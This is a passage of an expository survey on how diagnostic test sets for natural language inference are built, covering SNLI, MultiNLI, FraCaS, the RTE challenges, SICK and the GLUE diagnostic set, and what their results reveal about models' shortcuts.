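# Diagnostic test sets for natural language inference: how they are built and what their results show

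## Natural language inference and the purpose of a diagnostic set

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one short text (the hypothesis) follows from another that is taken as given (the premise). The usual version has three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, treat the task as a test of understanding because almost anything in a sentence can affect the answer, including word order, a quantifier such as "every", or a pronoun. Knowledge of the world can also affect it, as Lappin (2026) points out in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*.

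Take the premise "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Saturday."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour bought a bicycle from Maria. | entailment | If Maria sold it to the neighbour, the neighbour bought it. |
| Maria gave her bicycle to the neighbour as a present. | contradiction | A sale is not a gift. |
| Maria needed the money. | neutral | Perhaps, but people sell bicycles for other reasons too. |

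In logic, a hypothesis follows from a premise only if it holds in every situation in which the premise holds. In most NLI datasets, a hypothesis that is very likely given the premise also counts as following from it, though people dispute how likely it must be. The task is also known by an older name, recognising textual entailment (RTE), and papers that use this name usually call the premise the "text". Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, prefers the older name because "natural language inference" could equally describe answering questions or judging the sentiment of a review. Most researchers use the two names interchangeably.

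A two-label version merges contradiction and neutral into *non-entailment*. In the bicycle example, the purchase is still an entailment, and both the gift and the need for money become non-entailments. The merger loses the distinction between contradiction and neutral, but it also removes some hard labeling decisions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) pairs the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Strictly, the pair is neutral, because the two may have helped each other, but most readers would assume that only the judge helped, which suggests contradiction. Both labels become *non-entailment* in the two-label version, so the makers of the set don't have to choose between them.

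### SNLI and MultiNLI

Two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, supplied most of the training data behind the results that later sections discuss. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced the earlier one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption describes two dogs running through a field, and a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are chasing a stick (neutral) or that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). The original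 caption became the premise and the new captions became the hypotheses, with equal numbers of each label by design.

The captions came from Flickr30k, an existing collection of roughly 160,000 captions for 30,000 pictures. Bowman and colleagues chose pictures to make it clearer whether two sentences are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. A caption removes most of that doubt by tying both sentences to a single scene.

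SNLI contains 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier resource of its type. For roughly a tenth of them, four other workers each chose a label. The gold label, which the makers treat as correct, is the one that got at least three of the five votes, including the original writer's. About 2% of the pairs labeled this way had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

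Captions use a narrow range of English because they describe what a camera can record. They seldom involve the past, what somebody believes or what ought to happen. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017; conference version June 2018) introduced MultiNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, to widen that range. It kept the procedure but changed the premises. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten genres of American English. Nine come from the Open American National Corpus, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides, magazine articles and the report of the 9/11 Commission, and the tenth is fiction. A group of 387 workers wrote three sentences for each premise: one that had to be true, one that had to be false and one that could be either.

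MultiNLI's training data include only five of its ten genres. The test data cover all ten and are split into a "matched" half, drawn from the five training genres, and a "mismatched" half, drawn from the other five. The mismatched half tests how well a model handles unfamiliar subjects and styles.

### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

Corpora like these are split into sets for different uses. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (trying out settings) and 10,000 for the final test. During training, the model predicts a label for a pair, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the gold label and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. The test pairs are not used in training. The main score is accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the model gives the gold label.

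Since about 2018, few models have been trained from scratch. Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of ordinary text, where its task is to fill in missing words or predict the next one. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task, such as the pairs in MultiNLI. BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in many studies of diagnostic sets, works this way. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) puts BERT's pretraining text at about 3.3 billion words.

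Large language models made prompting common as a second method. The researcher gives the model a premise and a hypothesis and asks for one of three labels, without changing the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use both, with five examples in the few-shot case, and ask for a one-word answer. Where they can run a model themselves, they compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answer words and take the highest, instead of having it generate text.

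Wording matters more in a prompt than in fine-tuning, where thousands of examples show what the labels mean. The prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines all three labels, with entailment as a hypothesis that is "most likely true given the premise". A zero-shot prompt in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the two-label version, "entailment" or "other", and defines neither label. Models given these two prompts are therefore doing slightly different tasks.

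### Why a test set from the same source is not enough

Splitting one collection at random into training and test data can expose a model that has merely memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned a wrong rule that works throughout the collection. Linzen explains how such rules arise in NLI. A worker who has to write a contradiction will often just negate the premise, changing "the man is sleeping" to "the man is not sleeping". A worker who has to write an entailed sentence has much less reason to use "not". The word therefore becomes associated with the contradiction label in both the training and test data, and a model that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears gains accuracy on both. But the rule is not valid, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

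A rule like this is a *shortcut*, meaning that it often gives the right label in the data but is not valid inference. It works because "not" is tied to one label, a regularity that is an *artefact* of how the workers wrote their sentences. McCoy and colleagues observe that nothing in ordinary training steers a model away from a shortcut, since training responds to errors and a good shortcut produces few of them.

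*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general point with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort these pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels. More pictures made the same way can't show which rule a model follows, because all three rules give the right answers. One batch with the shapes in new positions is enough to show whether a model relies on position.

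MultiNLI's mismatched half is of limited help here. Its subject matter is different, but crowd workers still wrote the hypotheses from much the same three instructions, and habits such as negating the premise come from the workers rather than the genre. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI corpus made this way will encourage models to learn shortcuts. Prompting also changes the situation but doesn't solve the problem. A prompted model may never have been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, but it can still use the clues in the test items, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that pretraining text from the web may contain the benchmark itself.

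### What a diagnostic set is

A diagnostic set is a test set built to isolate a specific phenomenon or to expose a suspected shortcut. A phenomenon here is a feature of language or reasoning that an item's answer depends on, such as negation, comparison or the order of events. A general benchmark like SNLI or MultiNLI instead mixes many kinds of examples and reports a single score.

Besides exposing shortcuts, a diagnostic set can test phenomena that are rare in ordinary text. Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that most benchmarks are drawn from collected text and reflect its proportions, so they measure the average case. Suppose that one pair in two hundred depends on understanding "unless". A model that gets all of those pairs wrong loses only half a percentage point, which nobody reading the score would notice. This concern dates back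 to at least the 1990s. FraCaS, a hand-written collection of inference problems, appeared in 1996, and Poliak cites Oepen and Netter, who in 1995 distinguished systematic, controlled "test suites" from "test corpora" of natural text and wanted researchers to use both.

The terms for diagnostic sets have never been standardized. Belinkov and Glass use "challenge set" and give "test suite" as a synonym, but Williams and colleagues put "challenge corpus" in the title of the paper on MultiNLI, which is a general benchmark. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) brought "stress test" into NLI from engineering, where it means running a system beyond its normal load to find out where it breaks. The paper also calls many of its items "adversarial". The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) defines the two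 terms separately. A stress test examines one type of reasoning or linguistic skill under controlled conditions, while adversarial data are designed to lower the scores of a class of models without causing difficulty for human readers. One set can easily be both. Recent usage is even looser, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applies "stress-testing" to a broad benchmark of formal proofs.

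From here on, "diagnostic set" refers to any such test set, whatever its makers called it, and "adversarial" refers only to items that somebody wrote or altered to defeat a model. Linzen makes a similar distinction between adversarial tests, which target the weaknesses of a particular system, and controlled sets written by experts, which define correct performance for any system.

### Testing an ability and testing for a shortcut

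Some diagnostic sets test whether a model has a particular ability, such as handling quantifiers. For example, "Every nurse on the ward speaks Welsh" entails "Every night nurse on the ward speaks Welsh". If "some" replaces "every" in both sentences, the first no longer entails the second, because the only Welsh speaker may work days. The makers of such a set collect many items like these, vary the nouns and verbs so that no single word decides the outcome, and measure how often the model is right.

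Other sets test whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. HANS, built by McCoy and colleagues, targets models that merely match words. In their opening example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made up of its own words. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", the first method gives the right answer, but the second still gives "entailment", which is now wrong. Because HANS includes many such items, McCoy and colleagues can predict which part of the set a word-matching model will fail and which wrong answer it will give.

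Naik and colleagues build both sorts of test. Their "competence tests" cover antonyms and numerical reasoning. Their "distraction tests" add irrelevant material to existing pairs, without changing the correct label, to see whether the additions cause the model to make errors. Their "noise tests", made of spelling errors, fit neither aim very well and are closer to a check on how a model handles careless typing.

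The same items can serve both aims, as the nurse pairs do. A model that only matches words must give the same answer to the "every" pair and the "some" pair, so it will get one of them wrong. The aims should still be kept separate because they support different conclusions. Failure on a quantifier item doesn't identify the cause, since the model may have misunderstood the word "ward". If a model fails a shortcut item in the predicted direction, that is evidence for one particular explanation. Success on a shortcut test is a weaker result, because it shows only that the model does not rely on that one rule.

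Whatever the aim, makers build a diagnostic set in much the same stages. They choose phenomena from linguistic theory or from a list of mistakes that existing models make. They produce pairs by hand, by altering pairs from an older corpus, or from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for different words. They check the pairs for clues, often by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. If it scores higher than always guessing the most common label would, the hypotheses contain clues to the answers. The makers then fix the gold labels, by rule or by asking people, and score the models, ideally on each phenomenon separately. Last, they interpret the scores by asking whether a failure comes from the model's design, its training data or the items themselves. In practice the stages overlap, and makers who find a clue late have to go back and rewrite their pairs. Some phenomena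 are never tested. Naik and colleagues found that ambiguous sentences were a common cause of error but built no test for them, because people could not agree on the answers either.

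## The first data sets: FraCaS and the RTE challenges

In the mid-1990s, a group of semanticists (linguists who study meaning) wrote the FraCaS problems by inventing sentences for each phenomenon that their theories tried to explain. The organisers of the RTE challenges, which began in 2005, instead started from news stories and other real text and asked what a search engine or a translation program would have to infer from it. A FraCaS score can therefore be traced to a phenomenon, but it is a poor guide to how a system would cope with a newspaper. An RTE score is a better guide to that, but it is hard to trace to a particular phenomenon.

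### FraCaS

FraCaS, short for "A Framework for Computational Semantics", was a European project. Its test problems appear in the project report *Using the Framework* (1996), by Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, who knew of no commercial application at the time with a substantial semantic component. There were, however, several competing formal theories, each with its own notation, and the project needed a test that favoured none of them. It therefore put both the input and the question in plain English. A system reads one or more sentences and has to say whether a further claim follows. Cooper and colleagues thought this the best available test of understanding because they regarded the ability to draw inferences as a central part of understanding, not merely a sign of it.

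Cooper and colleagues also saw that a test made up only of valid inferences would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating", since a program that always answered "yes" would get full marks. But no program can identify every invalid inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", because that logic is undecidable. A program that finds no proof may not have searched for long enough. Cooper and colleagues considered using only conclusions that the premises either prove or refute, and thought this might do for a start. In the long run, they also wanted conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute, because people can recognize that countless statements don't follow from what they have just read.

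The finished suite has 346 problems in nine sections.

| Section | Problems | Typical matter |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 | "every", "some", "no", "few" |
| Temporal reference | 75 | tenses, "before" and "after" |
| Ellipsis | 55 | omitted words, as in "Ann sings and Ben does too" |
| Plurals | 33 | whether people act together or one by one |
| Comparatives | 31 | "faster than", "as many as" |
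| Anaphora | 28 | what "she" or "it" refers to |
| Adjectives | 23 | "former", "large" |
| Attitudes | 13 | "knew that", "saw" |
| Verbs | 8 | completed and uncompleted actions |

Most researchers use MacCartney's machine-readable version, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. According to its accompanying notes, 192 of the problems have a single premise and the rest have between two and five. The answer is "yes" for about 52% of the problems, "don't know" for 27% and "no" for 9%. The remaining 12% have qualified answers, such as "Yes, on one reading".

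In the quantifier section, for example, problems 022 and 023 drop the words "on time" from the premise, while problems 038 and 039 add them.

| Problem | Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | No delegate finished the report on time. | No delegate finished the report. | don't know |
| 023 | Some delegates finished the survey on time. | Some delegates finished the survey. | yes |
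| 038 | No delegate finished the report. | Some delegate finished the report on time. | no |
| 039 | Some delegates finished the survey. | Some delegates finished the survey on time. | don't know |

Delegates who finished on time are a subset of those who finished. "Some" supports inference from the subset to the larger group: if some delegates finished on time, then some delegates finished. Semanticists call this pattern upward monotone. "No" is downward monotone, meaning that it supports inference only from the larger group to the subset. If no delegate finished, then no delegate finished on time, but if no delegate finished on time, they may all still have finished late. A system that always drops "on time" therefore gets problem 023 right and problem 022 wrong.

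Problems 022 and 023 differ in more than the quantifier. Problem 022 concerns a report and 023 a survey, and "delegate" is singular in one and plural in the other. A system could in principle answer them differently for reasons unrelated to the quantifier. Makers of more recent sets try to avoid this by changing one thing at a time.

The hypotheses in the table are MacCartney's. The original problems end in questions, such as "Did some delegates finish the survey?", and MacCartney wanted statements that could be true or false. A program turned each question into a statement, and MacCartney then checked and edited the results. Twelve problems also needed new wording. For example, the question in problem 038 was "Did any delegate finish the report on time?", and since "any delegate finished the report" isn't English, "any" became "some". The conversion put FraCaS in the format the rest of the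 field was adopting, where "yes" corresponds to entailment, "no" to contradiction and "don't know" to neutral.

Some FraCaS answers did not fit the standard labels. For the premise "Few great tenors are poor" and the question of whether there are great tenors who are poor, the semanticists answered "Not many". MacCartney marked that problem as undefined and used personal judgment to map other complicated answers onto the standard labels. FraCaS scores therefore depend on one researcher's reading of several dozen awkward cases.

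The suite is also very small. In the section on verbs, each item is worth 12.5 percentage points, so a section score is at best a rough indication. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues add in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection* that the examples are invented and mostly logical, and that the suite doesn't separate different sorts of inference. For example, the premise of one problem is "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract in 1992", and it follows that ITEL won. FraCaS treats this as ordinary logic. But the conclusion still follows if Smith did *not* know that ITEL had won, which is typical of a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted. A test of presupposition would include both versions, and FraCaS has only the first.

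Ordinary readers don't always agree with the semanticists' answers. In a pilot study, Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues asked 46 people, most of them employees of the University of Gothenburg, to answer 15 of the FraCaS problems. The participants largely agreed with FraCaS where its answer was "yes" or "no". Their answers varied most where it was "don't know", and some answered "yes", perhaps because they drew on background knowledge. This suggests that the "don't know" answers are less reliable than the others. The pilot can't give an error rate for the whole suite, because most participants were native speakers of Swedish and the researchers deliberately included problems they thought doubtful.

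Cooper and colleagues wrote that FraCaS lacked the great majority of inference patterns, and that solving its easier problems in isolation should perhaps not count for much. They thought it much harder to confirm the same inference from a long text, where a reader first has to find the sentences that matter. The RTE challenges introduced this harder task several years after they began.

### The first RTE challenge

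RTE came out of engineering, and Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first challenge for PASCAL, a research network with European Community funding. Their overview in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) begins with a problem that affects quite different kinds of programs: people can express the same thing in many ways. A question-answering program asked what Peugeot makes should be able to use a sentence about a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory". A program that summarises several news articles should notice when two sentences repeat the same information. Researchers had been solving this problem separately for each application, and the organisers wanted a common test for it.

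Annotators collected pairs from seven application settings: information retrieval, news articles about the same event, reading comprehension, question answering, information extraction (finding facts of a fixed type in text), machine translation and the automatic collection of paraphrases. For question answering, an annotator took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", found a passage that mentioned "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon", and turned the question and answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". For machine translation, annotators paired a machine translation of a sentence with a human translation. For paraphrases, they rewrote a news sentence using paraphrases suggested by a program, and a bad suggestion produced a negative pair.

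The two labels, true and false, were equally common. The organisers defined entailment by what people would typically infer, and accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. One text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he could have been wounded that May and died the following year, but the label is "true". Annie Zaenen and other linguists soon objected to this looser standard. The annotators also ignored differences of tense, because the two sentences might come from documents written at different times.

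Labels of this kind depend on people agreeing, so two people judged each pair. The first was the annotator who created it, and the second saw the two sentences without their source. They agreed on about 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. With two equally common labels, people guessing at random would agree half the time, and 80% is six tenths of the way from 50% to 100%. The organisers discarded every pair on which the judges differed, and one organiser then removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. In total, they removed about a third of the material, leaving 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test.

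The remaining labels are fairly dependable. One participating team labeled the whole test set independently and matched the official answers 95% of the time. But the test leaves out inferences that people find debatable, which are common in real text. The organisers did not claim that the mix of pairs was representative. They had steered annotators towards pairs that were neither trivial nor too difficult, and they warned that scores would not predict performance in any particular application.

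Sixteen teams submitted systems, and accuracy mostly fell between 50% and 60%, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. A simple program from outside the competition scored 56.8%. It measured only how many words the two texts shared and learned from the development pairs how to use that figure. Among the systems that answered every item, only two runs did better, both at 58.6%. Five teams used logical theorem provers, the tool the FraCaS project had had in mind, but gained no clear advantage. Accuracy also varied widely between settings. It reached 87% on pairs from news articles about the same event, and for some systems this setting accounted for their entire lead over chance.

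The organisers had asked annotators to avoid a strong connection between word overlap and entailment, so that systems could not succeed just by counting shared words. The annotators seem to have overcorrected. Among pairs with very high word overlap, the organisers found more negative pairs than positive ones, and they noted that this had affected the design or performance of several systems. A system could gain from the shortcut of answering "false" when the two texts shared the most words. McCoy and colleagues later built HANS to detect the opposite shortcut.

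Word matching can miss a reversal of who did what to whom. Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid entered the 2005 RTE challenge with a program that used BLEU, a formula that scores machine translations by counting the word sequences they share with a human translation. They pointed out that BLEU would accept "The English students killed the German Officer" as following from "The German officer killed the English student". Their program scored 49.5% on the full test set, no better than chance. Their example has the same form as the judge-and-actor pairs in HANS, but in 2005 nobody had yet built a test set around such examples.

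### How much of the test was grammar?

A single accuracy figure could not show what kind of knowledge the systems lacked. In another paper in the PASCAL volume, Lucy Vanderwende, Deborah Coughlin and Bill Dolan of Microsoft Research investigated this by hand. Two linguists read all 800 test pairs and decided whether a perfect grammatical analysis would be enough to answer each one. They defined grammar broadly, to include who does what to whom, some pronouns, and regular alternations such as "Schroeder's election" and "Schroeder was elected".

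Grammar alone was enough to judge 37% of the pairs, and grammar with a general thesaurus was enough for 49%. The most frequent alternation, found in roughly a quarter of the data, turned a descriptive phrase into a separate sentence. For example, "The Alameda Central, west of the Zocalo, was created in 1592" entails "The Alameda Central is west of the Zocalo", and a program only needs to parse the first sentence to recognize this. A sentence about a "three-day G8 summit" entails that the summit will last three days, but no rule of grammar or ordinary thesaurus entry connects the two expressions.

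The 37% is less encouraging when split by label. Without the thesaurus, the linguists judged 78 pairs true and 217 false. Since the test set had 400 pairs of each kind, grammar was enough to decide about half of the non-entailments but only about a fifth of the entailments. Many of the false pairs were easy because the hypothesis had almost no structure in common with the text. For example, one text describes an ambulance crew finding a kidnapped baby girl, and its hypothesis is that a baby girl bought an ambulance, which can be rejected with much less than a full understanding of either sentence.

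These judgments also assume an ideal parser, which nobody had, and Vanderwende, Coughlin and Dolan expected a real system to do worse. The two linguists initially agreed on only 72% of the pairs, mostly because they found it hard to decide whether a missing grammatical connection justified the answer "false" or no answer at all. The analysis still gave the RTE community an estimate of how much of the test depended on a particular kind of knowledge, which the competition had not provided. Vanderwende and colleagues had to produce this estimate after the fact, pair by pair, because the makers of the test had collected pairs by application and not by phenomenon.

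### From pairs to documents: RTE-2 to RTE-7

The organisers spent the next six years making the task more realistic. For the second challenge, in 2006, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues took most pairs from the output of actual systems (*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*). This helped particularly with negative pairs, because software can make mistakes that an annotator might not think of. For example, given a text saying that Slovenia has 2 million inhabitants and 5.5 thousand professional soldiers, a question-answering program might pick the wrong number, which gives the hypothesis "Slovenia has 5.5 thousand inhabitants". The best scores rose to about 75%.

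The third challenge added longer texts, up to a paragraph, which made up about 17% of the test set. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, hoped these would push systems to follow references from one sentence to the next, and several teams did add components to work out what pronouns referred to. Three people now judged every pair, with average agreement of about 88%. The organisers removed 19% of the pairs because the judges disagreed, usually when the hypothesis was more specific than the text or stated as fact what the text gave as someone's opinion.

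Accuracy in the third challenge ranged from 49% to 80%, but the top system was eight points ahead of the second-best, and most teams scored between 59% and 66%. Giampiccolo and colleagues mention that one team reached about 61% by tagging parts of speech and measuring how similar the two strings were. After two years of work on grammar, logic and lexical databases, the typical system was only slightly more accurate than a method that compared surface forms.

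As part of the third challenge, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also ran a pilot in which systems could answer "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no". From RTE-4, in 2008, all the data had three labels, split into 50% entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction. The extra label made the task harder. The best scores that year were 68.5% with three labels and 74.6% with two.

The largest change came in RTE-6, which dropped ready-made pairs from the main task after a trial in RTE-5. Systems received a hypothesis and a set of news articles and had to find every sentence that entailed the hypothesis. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, describes the RTE-7 version, in which an ordinary search engine first retrieved up to 100 candidate sentences for each hypothesis and the systems judged those. Systems needed the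 surrounding article to judge the candidates properly. For the hypothesis "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner", one correct sentence refers to "the Texan" and "his first Tour win", and earlier sentences in the article make clear that these mean Armstrong and the Tour de France.

Searching documents also lowered the share of entailments, which earlier challenges had fixed at half. The RTE-7 test set contains 22,426 judgments, of which 1,308, or about 6%, are entailments. A system could therefore reach 94% accuracy by always answering "no", so the organisers used the F-measure, which combines the share of a system's chosen sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that it finds. The best system scored 48.0, compared with 37.4 for a baseline that accepted the search engine's five highest-ranked sentences.

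That comparison helps somebody building a summariser decide whether to add an entailment component to a search engine, but it is much less useful for finding out why the other half of the problem remained unsolved. A system might miss a sentence because of a pronoun, a paraphrase, a date or a fact about cycling, and many sentences involve more than one of these. In an earlier trial, the search engine had also missed about a fifth of the entailing sentences, which no system could then recover. By 2011 the RTE task was a very different test of inference from FraCaS.

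### Taking the pairs apart

Some of the challenge organizers were aware of the problem. Teams would build a component for one type of inference, such as synonyms or negation, and find that it hardly affected their RTE score. This could mean that the component was useless, that the phenomenon was too rare in the data to matter, or that other difficulties in the same pairs were hiding its effect. In *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues (2010) proposed splitting each RTE pair into several pairs, each depending on one phenomenon.

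An annotator first lists the phenomena that connect the text to the hypothesis. For each of them the annotator finds a general rule, applies it to the relevant part of the text and leaves the rest alone. The result becomes a new hypothesis, which then gets a label of its own. One RTE-5 text begins with "Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderon", and the hypothesis is that Calderon is Mexico's *outgoing* president, a contradiction. The annotators divided it into three pairs:

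| Change to the text | Phenomenon | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "new president" becomes "outgoing president" | opposite meanings | contradiction |
| "Mexico's new president" becomes "the new president of Mexico" | different grammatical form | entailment |
| the opening phrase becomes "Felipe Calderon is Mexico's new president" | descriptive phrase turned into a sentence | entailment |

Only the first change produces the contradiction. Testing a system that gets the original pair wrong on all three may show whether the opposition or the grammar caused the error. Sometimes two steps affect the same word. Getting from "recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize" to "won the 2007 Nobel Prize", for example, requires turning the noun "recipient" into the verb "received" and then replacing that verb with its synonym "won". In such cases, the annotators used the result of the first step as the text for the second.

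The method produced 206 single-phenomenon pairs from 90 RTE-5 pairs, 30 for each label, according to the published count. The files available in FBK's *TE Specialized Data Sets* contain 203. The two annotators chose exactly the same phenomena for 58 of the 90 original pairs. They processed about four original pairs an hour and estimated that one person would need about two and a half months to process all 1,200 pairs in RTE-5.

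Reasoning was the largest group, with 67 of the 206 pairs, and most of those relied on general background knowledge. This is consistent with Vanderwende's finding that grammar and a thesaurus left half the test undecided. The method also produced few negative examples. More than three quarters of the new pairs were entailments, because even a pair that is false overall usually contains several steps that are individually valid. Of the 30 "unknown" pairs, 19 yielded no new pairs, because their hypotheses introduced information unconnected to the text. Some phenomena had no negative examples. All 18 pairs in the group that combines vocabulary with grammar are entailments, so a program that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on it. FraCaS was meant to avoid this weakness in 1996.

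Bentivogli and colleagues tried to create the missing negative examples. Reversing a rule turns "Mangroves are a kind of tree" into "Trees are a kind of mangrove", and replacing a synonym with an opposite turns "won the prize" into "refused the prize". Two annotators found the work slow and difficult and often disagreed, and the problem remained unsolved. The diagnostic set of the GLUE benchmark (2018) later avoided this problem by leaving pairs whole and tagging each with all the phenomena it involves.

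At the same conference, *Syntactic Testsuites and Textual Entailment Recognition* (2010) isolated phenomena more mechanically, by generating sentences and their grammatical analyses from templates. Because the grammar of every item was known in advance, a program could search the failures for constructions that occurred unusually often. This method can produce many pairs about grammar, including negative ones, but it gives up the naturally occurring text that RTE had started from.

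### SICK: changing sentences by rule

The SICK data set ("Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge") lies between these approaches. *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for models that represent a word's meaning by the contexts in which the word occurs in large collections of text, and then combine these representations into one for the sentence. The researchers wanted to test the combining step without failures caused by unfamiliar names or idioms.

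The SICK data set was built from captions of photographs and descriptions of short videos. These sentences were first simplified by replacing names of people and places with general nouns and complicated verb phrases with plain ones, so that "The turtle followed the fish" became "The turtle is following the fish". Each simplified sentence was then changed by rule to get up to three new ones: one close to it in meaning ("The turtle is following the red fish"), one that contrasts with it ("The turtle isn't following the fish") and one that rearranges its words ("The fish is following the turtle"). The sentences were combined into about 10,000 pairs, which crowd workers labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

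The rules give SICK some of the control of FraCaS at nearly thirty times the size. The rearranged sentences are especially useful because a model that ignores word order can't distinguish them from the originals. But as with the judge and the actor in HANS, it can be unclear whether these pairs are neutral or contradictory, since the two animals may be following each other. People therefore still had to label the pairs, and later researchers corrected a considerable number of such labels.

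Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues note that, in simplifying the captions, SICK's makers removed names and simplified sentences with auxiliary verbs or modals (words like "might" and "must"). A high score on SICK is therefore little evidence that a model can handle sentences such as "The minister might have resigned". When a rule produces a contrast by inserting "not", it also leaves the same artefact as crowd workers do when they negate a premise.

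## Choosing and tagging the phenomena to be tested

FraCaS took its phenomena from semantic theory, and the RTE challenges took whatever phenomena their chosen applications supplied. Later sets have used both sources, as well as the errors that existing systems make and the shortcuts that researchers suspect those systems of taking. Each source produces a different, incomplete list of phenomena.

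### Four sources of phenomena

A semantic theory predicts the right answer even for sentences that nobody has written yet, which makes it easy to produce items and defend their labels. But theorists choose constructions that interest them, and some of these are rare. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) asked three experts to search 200 MultiNLI pairs for presupposition and implicature, two types of inference that semanticists have studied for decades. At least two of the experts agreed on only 11 pairs, and only one example was of a type that the researchers' own test set covers. Theories of meaning also tend to leave out knowledge of the world, which has no section in FraCaS.

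Researchers can also choose phenomena by analysing models' errors. Naik and colleagues, for example, based their stress tests on mistakes that models had made on MultiNLI. A list made this way concentrates on real weaknesses, but it can't include a weakness that the original data hardly test. Most people see at once that if there is no racing on a ranch, there is no horse racing there either. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, however, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) found only 77 inferences of this type among the roughly 393,000 pairs in MultiNLI's training data. A model could get every such inference wrong without anyone noticing in an error analysis. The list also depends on which models the researchers examined, and may be out of date a few years later.

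A researcher who suspects that models rely on a shortcut looks for sentences in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. The resulting set tests that suspicion well but will miss any shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Phenomena taken from applications matter in practice, but they come mixed together, and the rare ones get few items. Poliak pointed out in 2020 that researchers had used nearly all the phenomenon-based sets to test NLI models, but had seldom used them to test translation or summarisation systems. It was therefore unclear how much a weakness on one of these sets mattered to users of those systems.

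### The GLUE diagnostic set

The best-known attempt to cover many phenomena at once accompanies *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark that averages a model's scores on nine English tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues added a separate set of about 1,100 expert-written items to help developers understand what contributed to the average. They based their list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS. For each phenomenon, they looked for a real sentence in news, Wikipedia, Reddit or academic papers that they could easily adapt to show it, then edited that sentence to make a pair. They kept the edits small so that the two sentences would share most of their words.

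Each item has one or more of 33 tags, which fall into four broad categories.

| Category | Items | Finer tags | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | entailment between words, negation within a word ("unaffordable"), factivity, symmetry, redundancy, names, quantifiers | "John married Gary" entails "Gary married John" |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | core arguments, prepositional phrases, ellipsis, anaphora, active and passive, nominalisation, genitives, datives, relative clauses, scope of "and", intersective modifiers, restrictive modifiers | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke" |
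| Logic | 364 | negation, double negation, numbers, "and", "or", "if", universal and existential quantification, time, and upward, downward and non-monotone contexts | "I have had more than 2 drinks" entails "I have had more than 1 drink" |
| Knowledge | 284 | common sense, world knowledge | Hikes around Mt. Fuji are hikes in Japan |

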